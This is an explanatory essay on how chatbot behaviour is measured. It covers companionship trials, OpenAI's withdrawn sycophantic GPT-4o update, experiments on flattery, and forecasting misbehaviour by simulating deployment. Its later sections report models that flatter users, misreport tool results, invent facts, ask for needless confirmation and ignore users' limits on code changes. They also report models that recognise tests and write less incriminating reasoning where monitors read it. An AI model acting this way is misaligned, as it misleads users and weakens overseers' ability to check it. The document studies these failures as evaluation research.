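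The evidence has weaknesses. In the one-day group, 26 per cent of people dropped out, compared with 14 per cent in the two-week group. Participants knew what they were giving up and could guess what the researchers expected, although the one-day block was meant to reduce this problem. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support might well have refused, just as the most cautious bank customers stayed out of the password experiment.

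Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer or colder by adjusting the model's internal calculations, and had 2,028 British adults talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Eighty-nine per cent completed the study, a much higher share than in the OpenAI and MIT trial. People with a warmer model felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in AI companionship in future. Their loneliness and mental health were no better or worse than those of people with a colder model.

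Participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings collected from crowdworkers after one conversation, like much of the feedback companies use in training, would therefore overstate how engaging people find a warm chatbot over time.

Trials of companionship itself have produced mixed results:

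- *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a benefit from a week of daily chats. However, 23 per cent of the chatbot group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the control group, and people who got nothing from the chats may have been the likeliest to leave.
- A 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no overall difference in loneliness between chatting with a companion and playing word games.
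- Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes an experiment in which daily messages with a random person reduced loneliness over time, but daily messages with a supportive chatbot did not.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies differed in product, comparison group and length. But none of the participants had sought out the companion themselves, and results were less encouraging in studies of people who had. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare companion users with similar people. Companion users came to write more about other people and expressed more grief, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Neither study assigned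 companionship at random, and people often look for a companion when their lives are getting worse.

### How many people in crisis a trial would include

Some of the most serious cases are too rare to study in a trial of this size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. If that share is p, a trial with N participants should include N × p such people on average, and the chance that it includes none is (1 − p)ᴺ. The estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.07%, so a trial with 981 participants should include about 0.7 people showing signs of either in a given week (981 × 0.0007).

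| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million users | Expected among 981 people in a week | Chance of none that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 | 23% |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 | 23% |

(The 800 million comes from TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), and some users appear in more than one row.)

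A longer trial helps only a little. Over four weeks, the expected number of people with signs of suicidal planning is 1.5 if the same people show them every week, and just under 6 if different people show them each week. For psychosis or mania, the expected number is between 0.7 and 2.7.

Researchers would need many more of these people to learn how a chatbot treats them. If a chatbot responds dangerously to one in ten users who reveal suicidal plans, a study would need about 6,700 participants to expect one such response in a week. A study comparing two versions of the chatbot, with 50 of these users for each, would need about 33,000 participants per version.

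Counting messages makes the trial look more informative than it is. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 per cent of messages. At that rate, about 150 of the trial's more than 300,000 messages would contain such signs. But most of those would probably come from a handful of people, and researchers could learn little from 50 messages by one person about how the chatbot would respond to someone else.

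The true numbers in the trial may have been lower still. Participants had agreed to let researchers analyse their conversations on accounts created for the study, so anyone who also had their own account could discuss a crisis there instead. Researchers may also screen out vulnerable people for their safety. The trial excluded anyone who missed the daily survey more than three days in a row, which someone in a crisis could easily do. If people in crisis were half as likely as others to finish, the weekly figures would fall to about 0.3 for psychosis or mania and 0.7 for suicidal planning. But the personal prompts might have led some people to mention troubles they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

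OpenAI's estimates are uncertain too. The company warns that catching enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method can greatly change the figures. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 users reveal suicidal plans, and an automatic detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 7 of the other 9,990. It flags 15 people in all, or 0.15 per cent, when the true rate is 0.10 per cent. Nearly half of its alarms are false, even though it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand of the people who have no such plans. A detector that missed more real cases could put the rate too low.

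Even perfect detection would not show whether ChatGPT had helped or harmed these people. The records contain what users typed, but not what was happening in the rest of their lives or what would have happened without the chatbot. A trial could in principle measure the chatbot's effect, but researchers could hardly justify leaving people in danger with an experimental chatbot to see what happened.

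### Tests made of hard cases

Because crises are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on collections of difficult conversations. In October 2025 it compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version, on these tests and in conversations with actual users. The table shows how often the replies fell short of OpenAI's standards.

| Subject | Failures on the test, before → after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in production traffic |
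|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas, but in two of them it was larger than the improvement users experienced. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. This makes the older model look worse than it is in ordinary use, and so exaggerates the improvement. BlenderBot's safety filter was at a similar disadvantage when Meta tested it on conversations containing the unsafe replies that the filter had missed.

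OpenAI warns that the failure rates on these tests do not represent production traffic. The 8 per cent figure probably far overstates the chance of a bad reply in a typical conversation with someone with psychosis. The production figures are also uncertain, because what counts as a bad reply is partly a matter of opinion. Psychiatrists and other clinicians who judged the models' replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

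## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: testers' doubts and users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it before the release liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgement. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

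OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and explains how the company trained and tested the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second.

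OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Some of the flattery was merely silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. But OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

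### A reward for being liked

During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several things, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

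The company hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main score has the rest, the totals are

Honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply has the higher combined score as long as w is below one-third. At a weight of 10 per cent, it scores 0.77 and the flattering reply 0.63, but at 40 per cent it scores 0.68 and the flattering reply 0.72. Training would then favour flattery, even though the honest reply still does better on the main score.

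Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, give a more definite explanation than the company did. They report that the teams investigating the failure found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI first ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

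Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving new versions to some users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

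This test sampled real use better than almost any commissioned study, because unpaid users brought their own requests. It failed because a flattering model can do well on all three of the measures OpenAI looks at, which are thumbs up and down, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much people use the product. Similarly, BlenderBot's visitors seldom reported its inappropriate replies.

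The A/B test also wasn't an independent check on the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up and then counted thumbs up as evidence that the model was good. Picking the most popular of several candidate models meant selecting for users' approval a second time.

The hands-on testers were OpenAI employees with long experience of designing how its models behave. They knew the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should act, which discourages sycophancy. Their conversations were less typical of ordinary use than those in the A/B test, but the testers were judging whether the model should behave this way at all, while users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are roughly indicating whether they like a reply.

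OpenAI had not told the testers to look for sycophancy, though, and had no way to quantify their impression. The update had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of what it calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Organic data misled OpenAI at first, but it also helped to expose and correct the mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the most vocal users complained right away, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring that weekend. The complaints were in words, so they could explain what was wrong with the model, which a vote can't do.

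Why users liked the model in a test but complained about it after release is unclear. The people who complained may have been a small minority, in which case the A/B test correctly measured what most users liked. Or users may have tired of the flattery. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, a warmer chatbot lost much of its extra appeal. People may also have found the praise less convincing once they saw others posting the same compliments. OpenAI has not said what share of users disliked the update, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

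### Paid participants and their own quarrels

Controlled experiments can show how flattery affects people as well as whether they like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 models real requests for advice and checked how often the replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

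On average, the models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because for general requests the human rate was 39 per cent and the models' average was 48 higher, which would put it at about 87 per cent. However, these rates cover only replies that clearly took a side. For general requests, the median model did so in 885 of 3,027 cases, so most replies were not counted.

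Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either supported the writer or agreed with those users, and answered questions as if they were the writer.

In the third experiment, people discussed a quarrel of their own. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they recruited 1,713 people on Prolific and asked whether they had been in a situation "very similar" to any of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. The question screened out 881 people, and another 32 failed an attention check, which left 800. Each of them exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers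 had instructed to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. Participants earned $4 for 20 minutes.

The table shows how much the flattering replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Assigned quarrel, first experiment | Assigned quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
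| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated flattering responses more highly and were more inclined to use the model again. A company that relied on ratings and return visits would therefore favour the model that made people less willing to apologise.

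In the own-quarrel experiment, the assigned quarrels overstated the effect on people's belief that they were right by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and the effect on their willingness to make amends by a factor of 2 to almost 3. All four gaps are about 2.5 standard errors or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in the likelihood of using the source again are small enough that they could be.

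One likely reason is that people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and have already formed a view. Someone who has just read a stranger's story knows little beyond it and may repeat the chatbot's reply. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In the assigned quarrels, readers had found the writer at fault, and participants saw a single reply instead of having a conversation.

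Real quarrels also have a disadvantage, because nobody knows who was right, whereas Reddit readers had at least judged the assigned ones. If someone feels more justified after discussing their own life with an AI, it may have misled them, or they may have been right all along.

Even the conversations about participants' own quarrels differed from ordinary use. The researchers had asked for these quarrels, and chose fairly minor kinds of conflict to avoid causing distress. The quarrels were also in the past, so some people may have had no decision left to make. Participants were expected to stay for eight rounds, even if their chatbot kept telling them they were wrong. At home, many would have ended the conversation, so a critical chatbot may change fewer minds in real use than it did in this study.

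The biggest weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot. The researchers had told the critical version to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it isn't surprising that people preferred the flattering one. The criticism may also have made people more willing to apologise, in which case flattery explains only part of the difference between the groups. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

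OpenAI's A/B test fills part of this gap because it made a more realistic comparison, between a flattering model and the version people were already using. Users still preferred the flattering model. However, OpenAI published no figures, whereas Cheng and colleagues give exact ones for a comparison that few users would ever face.

Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest why users' thumbs-up ratings can't reveal flattery. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, about as often as they described the other version that way. Knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect them either. In the second experiment, flattery affected participants' judgement about equally whether they believed a person or an AI had written the reply, though they trusted it more if they believed a person had.

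### How clear was the warning?

The testers' warning, as OpenAI describes it, was vague. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. It's easier to side with them now that we know what happened, but a company that delayed every update for such a reason might never release anything.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these accounts are right, the testers had identified the fault before the release.

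Both accounts were given after the failure, when the testers had reason to remember their warning as specific and the managers had reason to remember it as vague, since each version makes its tellers look better. The Slack messages could show how specific the warning was, but they aren't public.

How much testers' doubts reveal about an update also depends on how often they object to updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to eight in ten of the faulty updates and three in ten of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to 8 faulty and 27 sound ones, so 23 per cent of their objections will be right. If they object to only one sound update in twenty, 64 per cent will be right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and hasn't said how many of them its testers disliked.

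The testers may have missed excessive sycophancy in March. The version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH dated from late that month, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If the testers did notice the problem in March, the company released that version despite their doubts.

But OpenAI could have taken a few days to check the update before deciding whether to launch or cancel it, which weakens the objection about hindsight. Even a warning that is right only 23 per cent of the time is a good reason to do so when hundreds of millions of people will use the model. Such a check was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own.

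### Testers' judgement in later releases

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

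The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, 64 per cent lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The fixed test therefore slightly understated the improvement, whereas two of OpenAI's mental health tests later that year overstated the improvements they measured.

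These results call for some caution, for the same reason the thumbs-up ratings did. If the scorer used in training resembled the one used in the tests, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that scorer detects, while subtler kinds could remain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their replies to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators", and an automatic evaluator can have quirks too.

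OpenAI has continued to turn experts' concerns into tests. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the October 2025 update to GPT-5. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it added tests of how a model handles emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. Human testers also try to get round the model's safety rules, but their results are clear because an attack either succeeds or fails. An impression that a model is slightly off is much harder to put into a release rule, and there is less public evidence that OpenAI now gives such impressions more weight.

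Users' approval still matters a great deal to the company. Some people complained that GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo. Its goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, and HH had also done well on daily use.

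Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview has a new, largely qualitative section with employees' impressions of using the model. According to an online summary, *Section 7*, Anthropic offers the impressions as illustrations rather than evidence, and included them partly because the public could not try the model.

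## Predicting ChatGPT's misbehaviour from real conversations

OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update used real conversations, but the company had to give users the new model to get them. It has since found a way to test a model on real conversations before releasing it. It takes conversations people have already had with ChatGPT, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply is bad. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and test it with data from four releases in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI can check each forecast by repeating the measurements after the release.

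### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, delete everything after each chosen message, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automatic audit searches the new replies for unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades every reply for each kind on the list. If 20 replies in 100,000 are hateful, the researchers forecast the same rate after the release. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, the same grader checks its real conversations.

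In the first section's notation (w for topic shares, r for misbehaviour rates), the two figures are:

Forecast = Σ w_old(k) · r_sim(k)

Outcome = Σ w_new(k) · r_new(k)

The forecast can therefore be wrong if people ask the new model for different things, or if the model behaves differently in the simulation than it does in ChatGPT.

Each simulation produces only one reply, so the user never reacts to the new model. Any earlier replies came from the old one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

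The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, use of the API and the coding tool Codex, and all conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something sensitive to discuss may be more likely to open a Temporary Chat or refuse to share their data, so the sample may underrepresent sensitive conversations. A close match between forecast and outcome can't rule this out, because both leave out the same conversations.

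The list has 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and most of the rest involve deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy, the fault in the April 2025 update, isn't on the list.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of predicting misbehaviour. The first assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which the company already used in launch decisions.

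As with OpenAI's mental health tests, failures are far more common on the difficult prompts than in replies to users. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21 per cent of the difficult prompts about harassment, but the grader found harassment in 0.063 per cent of its replies to users. The difficult prompts might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the previous one.

The researchers tested this on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, giving 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the rate among users rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

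Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 7. Counting ties as failures seems reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show that one has got worse. But OpenAI could fix this weakness by finding harder prompts about extremism.

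Both methods used messages from ordinary users. The result is therefore evidence that a random sample works better than a selection of difficult prompts, but we can't infer from it how well hired testers' conversations would have worked. Those conversations may resemble the difficult prompts in one respect, since a tester's job is to look for faults.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases. Almost any sensible guess would correlate well with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

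| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
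| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools' results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Overall, though, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those, but nobody knows before a release which kinds they will be.

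Eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's known rates by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five of them had the right direction. The other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking) showed a fall, but the rates rose. These are the worst mistakes in a safety test because they give false reassurance.

It is safer to compare one simulation with another, which is how the researchers got their 92 per cent, because shared errors partly cancel, as demand effects do in survey experiments. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2, whose true rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both estimates were too low, but comparing them suggests almost no change, whereas comparing GPT-5.2's true rate with GPT-5.4's simulated rate would suggest a large fall.

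The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than the difficult prompts did, but the evidence for this is fragile. The first forecasts, which the researchers registered on 6 March 2026, before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, before seeing the outcomes. These clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers later found a mistake that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. They no longer treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

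### A forecast 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the mix of requests then matched those in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated surroundings. These accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it.

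Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to chatbots through the public chat page and through the API, and found independent evidence that a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. One test used pairs of personal quarrels, in which the second version reversed who was morally in the right. A model that sides with the writer both times is probably just being agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times 28 percentage points more often on the chat page than through the API, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19 points more often. Someone studying flattery through the API could therefore greatly underestimate how much of it the public sees.

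The models also ranked differently through the API and on the chat page. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but lower on the chat page (90.8 against 93.9). Across nine tests, the average correlation between the two rankings of seven systems was 0.52. The rankings agreed best when scores were far apart. The correlation was 0.96 on a test of knowledge where scores ran from about 12 to 63 per cent, but only 0.11 on a test where every system scored between about 92 and 96.

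Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the chat page by adding system prompts published online. The API's answers then varied more from one attempt to the next, as they do on the chat page, but the average gap in accuracy only shrank from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These gaps are larger than the 3.4 points reported earlier because they ignore which side did better and cover fewer models. Other settings did not reliably close the gap either. The tests used standard questions, each in a new chat, so the gap in longer, natural conversations could be larger or smaller.

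The mix of requests also affects the forecasts, though less than the surroundings do. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which they did not do for these forecasts.

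Emotional reliance may be harder to predict. The forecast was a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level. If people grow attached to a model over many exchanges, adding a single reply from it to a conversation with its predecessor may not reveal the problem. The researchers didn't test that explanation, and part of the error may again have come from the surroundings.

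### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they open files, run programs and send requests over the internet. The files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time.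 With all of it, the judge did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

OpenAI now uses both kinds of simulation when it releases models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicts that, without other safeguards, 0.056 per cent of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. It calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. The simulation of internal coding work suggested that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several respects. For example, it more often ignored users' limits on which code it could change. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor.

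For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the company also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to detect.

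### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's records, but they can make similar forecasts from WildChat, a collection of conversations whose users agreed to have them published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts of misbehaviour rates based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or about 4 in 100,000.

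Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were also right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The signal is real but weak, and anyone choosing between two models would want a more accurate prediction.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, call the predictions "surprisingly accurate". They used five models, including the older o3, and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. Ninety-five per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so if the forecast was 10 in 100,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. They also ranked the five models on each kind of misbehaviour, which is a better check because common kinds of misbehaviour can't inflate the result. The average correlation between the WildChat ranking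 and the actual one was 0.57.

Encouragingly, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in the WildChat simulation as it had with ChatGPT's users. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, long before any model was known to do this, so old conversations can bring out a fault that is new to the model being tested.

WildChat did worst on six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in its short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors there were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight forms of misalignment, including these six. Perhaps they calculated the two averages differently, and one or two very bad forecasts dominate the larger figure. WildChat is clearly a poor guide to how agents behave, but the size of its errors is uncertain.

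An independent researcher would probably do worse than OpenAI did with the same conversations. OpenAI could run its models with the safety systems they have in real use, whereas an outsider would normally have to use the API. OpenAI's grader could also read the model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in Williams and colleagues' tests, though this difference could be due to chance.

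Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with a fully invented test. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether the responses showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model invents a situation and plays the user. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

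So invented conversations can sometimes rank models almost exactly as real ones do, although the rankings didn't match in the test of Pittsburgh's bus systems. The rankings may have agreed here because the 11 models, like Amazon's Alexa chatbots, differed enough to be easy to rank. Sheahan and Carroll add that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up, although its situations are meant to bring out rarer and more serious ones. If so, the agreement is little evidence of whether either method can predict a serious failure.

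### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell the two apart. One copy of the model read complete transcripts of another copy's work and classified each as one or the other. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, depending on the group of tests, and 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 5.1 per cent, for simulated conversations.

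The transcripts came from benchmarks, such as mathematics competitions, programming problems and staged opportunities to cheat. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A hired tester chatting about a made-up quarrel would leave fewer such clues, and the study didn't measure how often a model would recognise testers' conversations, so we can't assume that the rate would be 99 per cent.

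The real conversations that the detector labelled as tests came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. These labels were partly right, since some ordinary users do test the model.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. A second model therefore searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and any reasoning about how someone might be checking GPT-5.2's work.

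| GPT-5.2's reasoning mentions | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Being tested for alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| How someone might be checking its work | 62–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to make invented situations just as convincing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a language model summarise the tasks, then reran them with another model playing both the user and the tools. When shown a real session and a simulated one together, most of the models they tested did worse than chance at identifying the simulation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

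The institute mainly wanted to know whether a model would sabotage research on AI safety. When it added that temptation to the same simulated setting, the models could again tell the sessions from ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. The figures for the Opus 4.5 preview were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent.

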